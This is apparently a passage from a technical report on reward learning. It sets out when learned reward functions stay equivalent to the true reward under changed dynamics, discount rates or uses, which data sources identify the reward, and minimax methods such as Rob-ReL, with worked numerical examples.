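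Transitions that used to be impossible are a special case. Suppose the learned reward for reaching m by action a is a million, as before, but a now leads to m one time in a thousand and to h otherwise. The true value of a is 0.0006, but its value under the learned reward is about 1,000, so the agent picks a instead of b and loses almost all of the 0.6 it could have got from b.

The theorem shows that such rewards exist, but not that a learner will find one. A learner designed to prefer small or simple rewards may well choose a sensible reward, but the data from the old environment provide no evidence that this preference is right.

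The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the rewards. In the formula above, the error from a small change in dynamics is ε times an error in the gap x − y, so a small ε does much harm only if the gap is huge. If a reaches g with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, the learned value falls from 1 to −3 only if x − y = −400. Limits on the rewards and on the change in dynamics can therefore give some protection. For example, if the probability of g always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the true best action is always a, and the agent will always pick it as long as x and y differ by less than 4. The redistributed reward has a gap of 10. At a probability of 0.6, the learned value of a is 0, so the agent picks b and loses 0.6.

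Skalse and colleagues point out that their result relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. But restricting rewards to the form R(s, a) doesn't solve the transfer problem. In the running example, a would be worth 1 under such a reward, whatever its chance of reaching g. When that chance is 0.2, the agent would still pick a and lose 0.2.

Transfer can fail even if the true reward has the restricted form. Suppose there is no discounting and entering g or h gives no reward, but each is followed by one last step on which the agent has no choice. The true reward for this step is 2 from g and 0 from h. If the learned reward is instead 0 from g and 2 from h, a still has a value of 1 in the original task, so an expert would make the same choices under either reward. If a is then changed to reach g with probability 0.9, its true value is 1.8 but its learned value is 0.2. The agent picks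 b and again loses 1.2.

### A new discount rate

Potential shaping is safe under new dynamics only if the discount rate stays the same. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 now, or 0 now and 2 on the next step. With a discount rate of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 · 2 = 1.8, so the agent should wait. With a discount rate of 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so it should take the 1.

We can now shape the reward for a discount rate of 0.9, with Φ = 10 at the middle state, where the agent is waiting, and 0 elsewhere. The step into the middle state gives a reward of 0 + 9 = 9, and the step out of it gives 2 − 10 = −8. At 0.9, waiting is still worth 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. But at 0.4 it appears to be worth 9 − 3.2 = 5.8, so the agent waits instead of taking the immediate reward of 1, and loses 0.2. A potential of −10 causes the opposite mistake. The table shows the value of waiting in each case.

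| Discount rate | True value of waiting | Value with Φ = 10 | Value with Φ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | −4.2 |

With Φ = −10, lowering the discount rate from 0.9 to 0.8 is enough to make the agent take the 1 and lose 0.6.

In general, suppose the shaping term uses γ but the agent discounts at δ. The state that the agent enters on step t adds γΦ on the way in, with weight δᵗ⁻¹, and −Φ on the way out, with weight δᵗ. Together these come to

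δᵗ⁻¹(γ − δ)Φ(sₜ).

The agent therefore behaves as if it received a bonus of (γ − δ)Φ(s) each time it entered a state s. In the example the bonus is (0.9 − 0.4) · 10 = 5, which is the difference between 5.8 and 0.8.

Since Φ can be any function, setting Φ(s) = B(s)/(γ − δ) can produce any bonus B(s). As with redistribution, a change that has no effect in the old setting can have any effect in the new one. In both cases, the smaller the difference between the settings, the larger the numbers must be to do the same damage.

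People who provide demonstrations may not discount as the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate note that most work on learning from demonstrations assumes exponential discounting, the kind used in this report, although much behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight on future reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so no single discount rate fits.

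### Adding a constant

Shaping with a potential Φ stays harmless under every change of discount rate exactly when the leftover bonus is itself harmless in all environments. In an endless task, this means Φ has the same value in every state. Shaping then adds the same constant c to every reward, where Φ = −c/(1 − γ).

Adding c to every reward in an endless task adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the return of every policy. A different discount rate changes this amount, but it remains the same for all policies and cannot affect the choice between them.

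Adding c to every reward in an episode of n steps adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return. This amount depends on n, so a positive c favours longer episodes and a negative c favours shorter ones. In the example above, taking the 1 ends the episode after one step, and waiting ends it after two. Adding 1 to every reward at a discount rate of 0.4 makes the immediate option worth 2 and waiting worth 1 + 0.4 · 3 = 2.2, so the agent waits when it shouldn't. Subtracting 1 at a discount rate of 0.9 makes the immediate option worth 0 and waiting worth −0.1, so the agent doesn't wait and earns 0.8 less under the original reward.

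The constant potential breaks the rule that Φ must be zero at terminal states. The end of an episode can be treated as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. If the agent also received c on every step there, all policies would gain c/(1 − γ) and the constant would be harmless. Ordinary training code stops adding rewards when the episode ends, so anyone who shifts a learned reward to average zero should first check that all episodes have the same length.

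### Equivalence across all environments

Amin and Singh give an exact test for their behavioural equivalence, which covers every set of actions, every dynamics and every discount rate. For endless tasks in which the reward depends only on the state, they prove that two rewards R and R′ are equivalent exactly when

R′(s) = αR(s) + c for every state s,

for some positive number α and some constant c.

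To compare two reward functions, we can therefore rescale each one by subtracting its smallest reward from all its rewards and dividing by the range, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If a function's rewards are all equal, we set them to 0. The two functions are equivalent if and only if they match after rescaling.

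The running example fits this setting if each outcome is a state where the agent stays forever and collects the same reward on every step. The true rewards of 2, 0, 0.6 and 0 for g, h, m and n become 1, 0, 0.3 and 0. The doubled and shifted rewards become the same values. The redistributed rewards become 0, 1, 0.46 and 0.4, so they are not equivalent to the true rewards.

Suppose a leads to g with probability p and to h otherwise, while b leads to m, which has a reward of 0.3. An agent with the true reward prefers a when p is above 0.3 and b when p is below it. Any equivalent reward must make the agent switch at the same p, so it must put m 30% of the way from h to g. In the same way, gambles between the best and worst states fix the position of every other state, so equivalent rewards can differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement.

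This result excludes potential shaping, apart from the constant, for two reasons. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) usually depends on two states, so it cannot be part of a reward that depends on only one. Amin and Singh also vary the discount rate, which would make shaping harmful anyway.

Amin and colleagues set a stricter standard in one respect, because the human's part of the reward, θ, has to work when added to any task reward R, with the same discount rate in every task. They prove that two versions θ and θ′ are then equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant, so scaling θ is no longer harmless.

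This follows from the argument of Ng, Harada and Russell. Let F = θ′ − θ. Replacing θ with θ′ adds F to the total reward. Since R can be anything, F must be harmless whatever the rest of the reward is, so it must be potential shaping. In Amin and colleagues' setup, the reward depends only on the state being entered, s′, so F can depend only on s′ too. Φ must then be the same in every state, which makes F a constant. If rewards could depend on the whole transition, shaping with a Φ that varies between states would also be harmless, as long as the discount rate stayed fixed.

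Scaling fails because it changes how much a reward counts relative to another reward added to it. In the earlier example of a bonus for taking b, the agent should switch from a to b once the bonus exceeds 0.4, but with the doubled reward it switches only above 0.8. For bonuses between 0.4 and 0.8, it still takes a and loses up to 0.4 in reward.

In Amin and colleagues' driving example, doubling the learned reward for courtesy would make a car give up twice as much parking reward for the same courteous act. Halving it would make the car more willing to box in its neighbours. In the running example, the shift by 3 is harmless because it raises a, b and c equally, so the agent still switches to b at 0.4. Redistribution doesn't move the switching point either, provided the dynamics stay the same, because the bonus adds to the expected value of b.

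## Deciding which equivalence a given use requires

Anyone who plans to use a learned reward can start from the loosest standard, which requires only that the learned and true rewards have the same optimal actions in one task. Each "yes" to a question in this table makes the standard stricter.

| Question | Changes that stay harmless if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Will the dynamics change? | Positive scaling, potential shaping |
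| Will the discount rate or the episode length change? | Positive scaling, successor redistribution, and adding a constant if the choice of policy doesn't affect how long an episode lasts |
| Will someone add the reward to other rewards? | Potential shaping, successor redistribution |
| Might the agent end up with a policy that is not the best one? | Positive scaling, potential shaping, successor redistribution |
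| Will people read the reward as a statement of someone's preferences? | Positive scaling, potential shaping |
| Is the use still unknown? | None that is safe for every use |

If every answer is no, any optimality-preserving change is safe. If several answers are yes, only changes that appear in all the matching rows are safe. For example, a reward that has to work under new dynamics and alongside other rewards can differ from the true one by potential shaping, but not by scaling or redistribution. These are general rules, and a particular task may allow more changes.

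### Reasons for each answer

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a learned reward may encourage very different behaviour in even a slightly different deployment environment. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Like the swapped reward, the learned reward does no harm until the best option becomes unavailable.

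They also give a reason to treat changing dynamics as the normal case. Designers typically know the states, actions and discount rate exactly, but can learn the dynamics and starting states only by interacting with the environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore count two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by positive scaling and potential shaping.

A new starting state can cause the same problem if it lets the agent reach states it could not reach before, because the training data contain no evidence about those states. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose some rewards over others.

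The discount rate is easier to control, but Skalse and Abate remark that researchers tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate produced a given policy. It is therefore safest to answer no only if someone has recorded the rate and will keep it. The exception is a task in which actions don't affect the next state, such as sorting parcels that arrive in random order. The agent then never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount rate makes no difference.

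A new time limit can also cause problems, because potential shaping leaves an extra γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return if the episode stops after n steps in a nonterminal state sₙ. In the earlier example with a detour through s₁, where Φ(s₁) = 10 and γ = 0.9, a one-step limit would give the agent the shaping reward of 9 for entering s₁ without the penalty of 10 for leaving. Long limits are less of a problem because discounting shrinks the extra term. With γ = 0.99, it is 37% of the potential after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000.

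The scale of a learned reward matters if someone will add it to another reward, as the courtesy example showed. A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by treating the other concern as a constraint. In constrained planning, one of the applications Lazzati and Metelli list, the agent maximises the learned reward using only policies whose cost stays below a threshold. Doubling the learned reward then does not change which policies are best, since the threshold is in units of cost.

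But a limit can rule out the best policy, and the reward must then rank the remaining policies correctly. In the running example, if a has a cost, b and c have none, and the limit is zero, the swapped reward leads the agent to choose c, as it did when a was unavailable.

Skalse and colleagues give another reason to keep the whole policy ordering, which is that training is imperfect. If the learned reward correctly ranks only the optimal policy, a policy that scores close to the optimum under it can still have a low true return. Suppose the learned values of a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0.999, while the true values are still 1, 0.6 and 0. An agent that stops training within 0.001 of the highest learned value may settle on c and get a true return of 0 instead of 1.

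A reward with the right policy ordering doesn't have this weakness. By the earlier theorem, the true expected return in that task is the learned one multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so a policy that gets 99% of the way from the worst learned return to the best also gets 99% of the way on the true scale. If the task is small enough to solve exactly, the reward only needs to give the right optimal policies. A softened policy with a fixed β also needs the reward's scale to be right.

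The fifth question is whether the reward is a means to something else or is itself what we want to learn. Skalse and Abate point out that in imitation learning, where the aim is to copy an agent's behaviour, the inferred preferences don't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help with the copying. When the aim is to understand what someone wants, the inferred preferences have to capture that person's intentions as faithfully as possible.

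A reward that produces the right behaviour in every environment can still misdescribe what an expert wants. Skalse and Abate give an example of two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first reward is 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state. The second reward swaps these values. Under any dynamics, both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action, so an optimal expert could behave identically under both in every environment. Yet someone who read the rewards as descriptions of the expert would conclude from the first that the expert prefers staying and from the second that it prefers moving.

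To separate such rewards, they define a stricter relation, under which two rewards are equivalent if both give the same preference between any two lotteries over trajectories from the same state, including lotteries that no policy could produce. They prove that only positive scaling and potential shaping preserve all these preferences. Because shaping can still change individual rewards, readers should compare whole trajectories that start in the same state. For example, a reward of −10 for leaving a state may only cancel a bonus for entering it.

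Finally, the use may be unknown. Lazzati and Metelli cite four earlier papers for their view that this is rare, and they seem right about the kind of use. But someone can know that a reward is for planning without knowing the dynamics in which an agent will plan, and a group that publishes a reward model may not know what others will do with it. For an unknown use, Lazzati and Metelli suggest treating the reward itself as the target and measuring error by its distance from the true reward. With straight-line distance, even doubling the reward counts as an error.

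### The cost of asking for too much or too little

A strict standard requires far more information. In the earlier task with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries, but only 30 independent numbers matter for comparing policies under fixed dynamics. Getting the right preferences between all lotteries over trajectories requires 390, because only the 10 directions of potential shaping leave those preferences unchanged. Collecting data on the additional 360 is a waste for a robot that will never face new dynamics.

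Lazzati and Metelli describe the usual response to ambiguity about the reward as gathering more feedback, or making more assumptions about it, until almost one reward is left. They object that the feedback may not be available and the assumptions may be too strong. Skalse and Abate call it redundant to study equivalence relations stricter than the policy ordering for the learning methods they consider, because these methods cannot guarantee transfer. But the policy ordering is still too loose a standard for someone who needs transfer, and the lack of a guarantee is a reason to change the data or the method.

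A strict standard can also reject a reward that would do no harm. Gleave and colleagues describe, for example, an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same average return, so optimising even a completely wrong reward does not lower it.

A standard that is too loose can fail without warning. Gleave and colleagues explain that researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. In the original environment, the reward that ranks the states A, C, B passes this test because the agent goes to A. The error appears only when A is unavailable, and by then the agent may be unsupervised.

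Developers who require a stricter equivalence than they need usually find out before deployment, when the data run out and many candidate rewards still fit, but those who require too weak an equivalence may find out from an accident. This is a reason to prefer the stricter standard when it is unclear whether the setting will change, especially if a bad action would be hard to undo.

### Three cases

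Suppose a warehouse robot that stays in one building can take a short aisle that is clear half the time, take a longer aisle that is always clear, or wait at the dock. These options correspond to a, b and c in the running example. Taking the short aisle is worth 2 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, taking the long aisle is worth 0.6, and waiting is worth 0.

The redistributed reward would give −4 for a clear aisle and 6 for a blocked one. It leads to the right choices as long as the aisle is clear half the time. The swapped reward ranks waiting at the dock above taking the long aisle, so an imperfectly trained robot might learn to wait.

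Task-specific equivalence is enough here, but the reward models should rank policies in the same order, not just share an optimal policy. The operator should also keep the discount rate and any time limit fixed. If the company later wants to save battery power, it can set a limit on battery use without knowing the scale of the reward, but it will have to find out the scale if it adds a penalty instead.

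When a controller is trained in simulation and used on hardware, the equivalence required depends on where the reward was learned and where an agent will optimise it. If engineers learn the reward in the simulator, train the controller there and then freeze it, no agent optimises the reward under the hardware's dynamics. Task-specific equivalence is then enough to produce the best controller for the simulator. That controller may still fail on the hardware if the simulator is inaccurate, but a better reward for the simulator would not fix this.

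The same reward has to work under two sets of dynamics if the controller keeps learning on the hardware, or if engineers infer the reward from demonstrations on real hardware and then use it in the simulator. Skalse and colleagues mention the move from simulation to reality as a common case of transfer in which the dynamics differ slightly.

An example from Skalse and Abate shows what can go wrong. A robot moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. In the first environment, which can stand for the simulator, the floor is slippery. A robot that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. In the second environment, the robot moves exactly as intended. The following two rewards fit their description.

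| Actual move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so no demonstration there could distinguish them. On the hardware, the robot goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

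Now suppose the hardware slips with some probability q, and is equally likely to slip to either side. Under the second reward, trying to go right is worth

−(1 − q) + 2q = 3q − 1,

and trying to go left is worth the negative of this. Under the first reward, the values are always 1 and −1. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order whenever q is above 1/3, and in the opposite order whenever it is below 1/3.

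This controller requires task-general equivalence over the slip probabilities the hardware might have. If measurements put q between 0.5 and 0.7, either reward will do. If nobody has measured q, the engineers should ask for a reward that works under all dynamics, though they can ignore differences in scaling and potential shaping as long as the discount rate stays the same.

A reward inferred to learn what a person values needs to meet the strictest of the three standards, because people will use it to draw conclusions about choices that the person never faced. It should rank all lotteries over trajectories correctly, so it may differ from the true reward only by scaling and potential shaping. If it is also meant to measure how strongly the person prefers one thing to another on a fixed scale, it can't differ by scaling.

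Lazzati and Metelli simulate a question of this kind. On a three-lane road, a person called Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner isn't given these values. It has to use six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference in expected return is 0.39.

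The rewards that fit the feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy Alice prefers. Their method returns the midpoint, 0.20, and reports that it could be wrong by up to 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the candidates could be wrong by up to 1.64. The simulation used the exact policies and dynamics, so none of this uncertainty came from estimating them.

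For this third use, reporting the range is better than presenting one of the candidates as Alice's values. Skalse and Abate also caution that no model of how human preferences lead to behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so they recommend carefully evaluating any reward inferred in this way.

### When the single task changes

One objection to the conclusion about the warehouse robot is that a task rarely stays fixed. The company may hire more staff, who block the short aisle more often, the floor may wear down, or a new shift may change where the robot starts. If every task eventually changes, it might seem that every reward should meet the task-general standard.

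The objection is right that fixed dynamics are an assumption, but the reward doesn't have to work under all dynamics. It only needs to give the right result throughout a stated range of environments. Let p be the probability that the short aisle is clear. As before, the best choice changes at p = 0.3. For a robot that optimises fully, the faulty rewards from the running example compare as follows.

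| Range of p | Redistributed | Compressed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | safe | safe | safe |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | fails above 0.54 | safe | safe |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | fails below 0.3 and above 0.54 | fails below 0.3 | fails below 0.3 |

An operator can accept any of these rewards if they expect p to stay between 0.4 and 0.5 and training finds the best policy, but none of them if they expect p to vary between 0.2 and 0.9.

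When the deployment environment is unknown, Gleave and colleagues similarly recommend comparing rewards over a broad set of plausible transitions but leaving out unlikely or impossible ones, because this gives a tighter bound on regret.

The range has to limit the transition probabilities, because Jenner and colleagues showed that a list of impossible transitions usually doesn't help. The range also has to stay accurate after deployment. The warehouse operator can log how often the aisle is blocked and stop relying on the reward if p leaves the stated range. An operator who can't monitor this needs a wider range from the start.

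## Checking whether the training data determine the reward well enough

Once we know which equivalence a use requires, we can check whether a given kind of data determines the reward up to that equivalence. The test from the first section requires that any two rewards that generate the same data also lead to the same result in the application. Nobody can check every pair of rewards, so Skalse and colleagues restate the condition as a comparison between two ways of grouping rewards.

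### Sorting rewards into bins

We can partition all possible rewards into bins, so that two rewards share a bin exactly when they produce the same data. With enough data, a learner can find the bin that contains the true reward, but the data can't help it choose among the rewards in that bin. The application gives a second partition, in which rewards share a bin when they lead to the same result.

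The data pass the test if every data bin fits inside a single application bin. The data partition is then a refinement of the application partition, meaning that it either equals the application partition or splits some of its bins into smaller ones.

The table sorts seven rewards from the running example into bins, separated by slashes. In that example, a leads to g (true reward 2) or h (0) with equal probability, b leads to m (0.6), and c leads to n (0).

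| Data or use | Bins |
|---|---|
| Data: optimal demonstrations | true, doubled, shifted, redistributed, compressed, swapped / zero |
| Data: softened demonstrations (β = 1) | true, shifted, redistributed / doubled / compressed / swapped / zero |
| Data: noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | true, shifted / doubled / redistributed / compressed / swapped / zero |
| Use: finding an optimal policy | true, doubled, shifted, redistributed, compressed, swapped / zero |
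| Use: ranking all policies | true, doubled, shifted, redistributed / compressed / swapped / zero |

As in the first section, optimal demonstrations are enough to find an optimal policy but not to rank policies. Their row matches the row for finding an optimal policy, but their first bin covers three bins of the last row, the one for ranking policies. The other two data sources are enough for both uses.

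A single pair of rewards can prove that data are insufficient, but proving sufficiency requires a complete list of the changes to the reward that would not affect the data.

Processing never adds information. If one can compute Y from X, two rewards that give the same X must give the same Y. Since the true and redistributed rewards have the same Q-values, no algorithm can learn from demonstrations in the original task that g is better than h.

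Sometimes neither of two partitions refines the other. In the earlier detour example, a potential of 10 at s₁ changes the Q-values at s₁ but not the return of any trajectory from s₀. Redistribution changes the returns of individual trajectories but not the Q-values. A learner that has both Q-values and returns can therefore rule out more rewards than it could with either alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when neither source's partition refines the other's, but they note that most common sources seem to leave similar ambiguity about the reward within a fixed task.

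### What each data source identifies

Demonstrations need an assumption about how experts act, and comparisons need one about how raters choose. The Bradley–Terry model, also called the Boltzmann model, assumes that a rater prefers a trajectory with return G₁ to one with return G₂ with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))).

The positive number β sets how reliable the rater is. If the returns are equal, the rater chooses each option with probability ½. As β grows, the rater behaves more like a noiseless one, who always chooses the higher return.

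Raters can compare whole trajectories, which begin in a starting state and run to the end, or fragments, which can begin in any state and have any number of steps, including none. They can also compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over whole trajectories.

The next table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data and known β. "Unreachable" and "impossible" mean that the rewards of unreachable or impossible transitions can take any value.

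| Data source | Identifies the reward up to | Enough for an optimal policy in the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert who sometimes takes each optimal action | Optimality-preserving changes | Yes |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert | Potential shaping, successor redistribution | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at starting states; unreachable | Yes |
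| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; unreachable | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling; at most any change that keeps the order of individual rewards and keeps 0 at 0; impossible | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; unreachable; full list unknown | Not always |
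| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries | Positive scaling, potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; unreachable | Yes |

If nobody knows β, positive scaling joins every noisy row, because doubling the reward and halving β produces the same data.

The rows for returns and comparisons follow from the telescoping sum. Shaping lowers the return of a trajectory from s₀ by Φ(s₀), so exact returns reveal the shaping unless Φ(s₀) is 0. A comparison depends on the difference between two returns, so any shift shared by all starting states cancels out. If two starting states had different potentials, comparing a trajectory from each would reveal the shaping.

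Fragments reveal more because a rater can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the rater prefers the transition with probability P, its reward must be

R = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

For example, a rater with β = 1 who prefers entering m to nothing at all 64.6% of the time must value m at 0.60.

It's hard to imagine asking a person that question, though. Skalse and colleagues also leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. If the two fragments in every comparison have equal length, adding a constant to all rewards changes both totals by the same amount, so the constant can't be determined from the data. This ambiguity is dangerous when the agent can choose how long an episode lasts.

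To apply the test, one looks up the changes that a data source leaves open and checks each against the table of uses in the previous section. Suppose the warehouse robot learns from an operator who makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes. The demonstrations leave shaping and redistribution open, but neither affects the ranking of policies in the same building, so the data pass. They still pass if the company adds a penalty for battery use, as long as someone knows β. They fail if the short aisle will be clear more or less often than it was during the demonstrations, because redistribution can then change the ranking.

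The first row assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Suppose two aisles are equally good, but the operator always uses the left one out of habit. Under this assumption, the learned reward will wrongly make the right aisle worse. The mistake doesn't matter much for planning, because the learned reward still won't make a bad action look optimal. Dropping the assumption causes a bigger problem, because the zero reward then fits the data again.

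### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes in the data carry information. An "inflated" reward that assigns 1.2 to m and agrees with the true reward everywhere else still ranks the outcomes correctly, with g above m and m above h. But it makes b worth 1.2, while a is worth 1 on average, so the agent chooses the sure outcome b over the gamble a and loses 0.4 of true return.

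The table shows how often a rater with β = 1 would prefer the first outcome in each pair.

| Comparison | Noiseless, either reward | Noisy, true reward | Noisy, inflated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| g over m | 100% | 80% | 69% |
| m over h | 100% | 65% | 77% |
| g over h | 100% | 88% | 88% |

A noiseless rater gives the same answers under both rewards, however many times someone asks. How often the noisy rater makes mistakes shows how large the gaps in reward between outcomes are. The log-odds of choosing g over m are 1.4, and those of choosing m over h are 0.6, so the reward of m is 30% of the way from that of h to that of g. The learner therefore also knows which gambles between g and h are better than m.

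Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes show only that the reward of m is between those of h and g. If a leads to g with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some rewards consistent with this order favour a and others favour b. This problem does not arise in a task without randomness, because every plan leads to one trajectory and the agent only has to pick the best one.

Longer tasks can sometimes reveal the size of a gap between rewards even without noise. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. A noiseless rater is indifferent between taking the better action once and taking the other action twice, because the discounted total is 1 + γ either way. This tie determines the ratio of the two rewards, so only their scale remains unknown. But most tasks won't contain such a tie.

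Asking the rater about the gamble itself is more reliable. A noiseless rater who can choose between m and an even chance of g or h will take the gamble, which rules out the inflated reward. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences between all such lotteries determine the returns up to a positive scale and a constant. Lazzati and Metelli propose a kind of question that comes close to this in practice. For example, the rater watches several recordings of two drivers and judges which one drives better overall.

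The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a rater chooses the worse outcome 10% of the time, however much worse it is. If a learner fits the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair from g, m and h, it will place m exactly halfway between h and g, because the data look the same wherever m really lies between them. The learner will then rate a and b as equally good.

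A wrong model of demonstrations causes similar problems. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward does not easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate also cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who proved that learning both from a single stream of data, with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions.

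### Measuring how much the remaining ambiguity can cost

Lazzati and Metelli argue that the yes-or-no test is hard to carry out except in simple cases. Their example with Alice combines a demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, and no row of the table covers that mixture. They also criticize the test for being all or nothing, as discussed in the first section.

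Their alternative starts from the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. Each piece of feedback adds a constraint that every reward in the set must satisfy. For example, a noiseless comparison requires one return to be at least as high as another. A demonstration by an expert who may be slightly suboptimal requires the expert's return to be within some amount t of the best.

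Formally, the application is to choose an output x, and a loss L(r, x) measures how bad x would be if r were the true reward.

| Use | Output x | Loss if r is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A policy | The best return under r minus the return of x |
| Imitating a given policy | A policy | The gap between its return and the return of x |
| Judging how much better one policy is than another | A number | The gap between x and the difference in their returns |
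| Learning the reward itself | A reward | The distance between x and r |

Most existing methods pick some reward from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that there is no particular reason to expect this to work well, and that the methods give no estimate of the loss. They instead choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss, which is called the minimax choice. The worst-case loss that remains is

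min over x of (max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)),

and they call it the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If it is 0, some output is perfect for every candidate reward. Their framework limits rewards to between 0 and 1. Some such limit is necessary, because otherwise one could make the worst-case loss as large as one liked by scaling up a candidate.

Optimal demonstrations show why the minimax choice is appealing. If an expert always picks a, the feasible set includes the zero reward, unless we assume that the expert shows every optimal action. All actions are equally good under the zero reward, so a method that selects it might choose c and lose 1. The minimax choice is a, which has zero loss under every reward in the feasible set.

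Lazzati and Metelli also give an example in which the yes-or-no test is too strict. An agent chooses once among three actions, and the feasible set contains only two rewards.

| Candidate | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reward | 1 − Δ | 1 | 0 |

Different actions are best under different candidates, so the data fail the test. But if Δ is 0.1, always taking action 1 loses at most 0.1.

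An agent that randomises can do slightly better. If it takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise, it loses 1 − p under the first reward and pΔ under the second. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/(1 + Δ), which gives an uninformativeness of Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, the agent takes action 1 about 91% of the time and loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing the two actions equally and give Δ as the uninformativeness. This seems to be a slip, because an equal mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is the true one.

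### What the minimax choice costs

Protecting against the worst case can increase the loss in a typical case. In the example with noiseless comparisons, suppose the learner knows that g is worth 2 and h is worth 0, but m could be worth anything in between. If the agent takes a with probability p and b otherwise, it loses p when m is worth 2 and 1 − p when m is worth 0. The minimax choice is p = 0.5, which gives an uninformativeness of 0.5. Since m is actually worth 0.6, this choice loses 0.2, whereas a learner that guessed any value below 1 for m would have lost nothing.

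The minimax choice also does not depend on how plausible each candidate is. Suppose there were good evidence that m is worth 0.6 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Always taking a would then lose 0.1 on average, compared with 0.23 for the coin toss. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no such probabilities are available. Someone who has them, and can tolerate an occasional large loss, would do better to minimise the average loss.

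When the output is a reward, the minimax choice can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose one candidate gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. A planner that takes the first or second action could lose 1, but the third action loses 0.5 under either candidate. The safest reward to give the planner is therefore one that ranks the third action highest, although neither candidate does. That reward is suitable for planning, but it would describe the person's preferences incorrectly.

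If the uninformativeness is too high, collecting more data can reduce it, and the same framework can help to decide which data to collect. In the gamble example, the rater could say whether m is better than an even chance of g or h. Either answer would show whether m is above or below 1, and therefore whether a or b is best, which would reduce the uninformativeness from 0.5 to 0. Lazzati and Metelli call this reduction the information gain, and suggest choosing the question whose least helpful answer would give the largest gain.

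### Rob-ReL

No single algorithm can find the minimax choice for every application. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds it for one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts and noiseless comparisons of trajectories or policies, so it doesn't use the information in raters' mistakes.

Rob-ReL works in three steps.

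1. It estimates from samples how often each policy visits each state and action. It also explores the environments in which experts gave demonstrations, because it has to know how well an expert could have done there.
2. It searches the feasible set for the smallest and largest possible difference in return between the two policies, m and M. This is a convex optimisation problem, the kind that standard methods can solve reliably, because expected returns are weighted sums of rewards.
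3. It outputs the midpoint (M + m)/2, and reports (M − m)/2 as the uninformativeness.

The midpoint is the minimax choice because an estimate x can be too high by up to x − m or too low by up to M − x, and the larger of these is smallest when they are equal.

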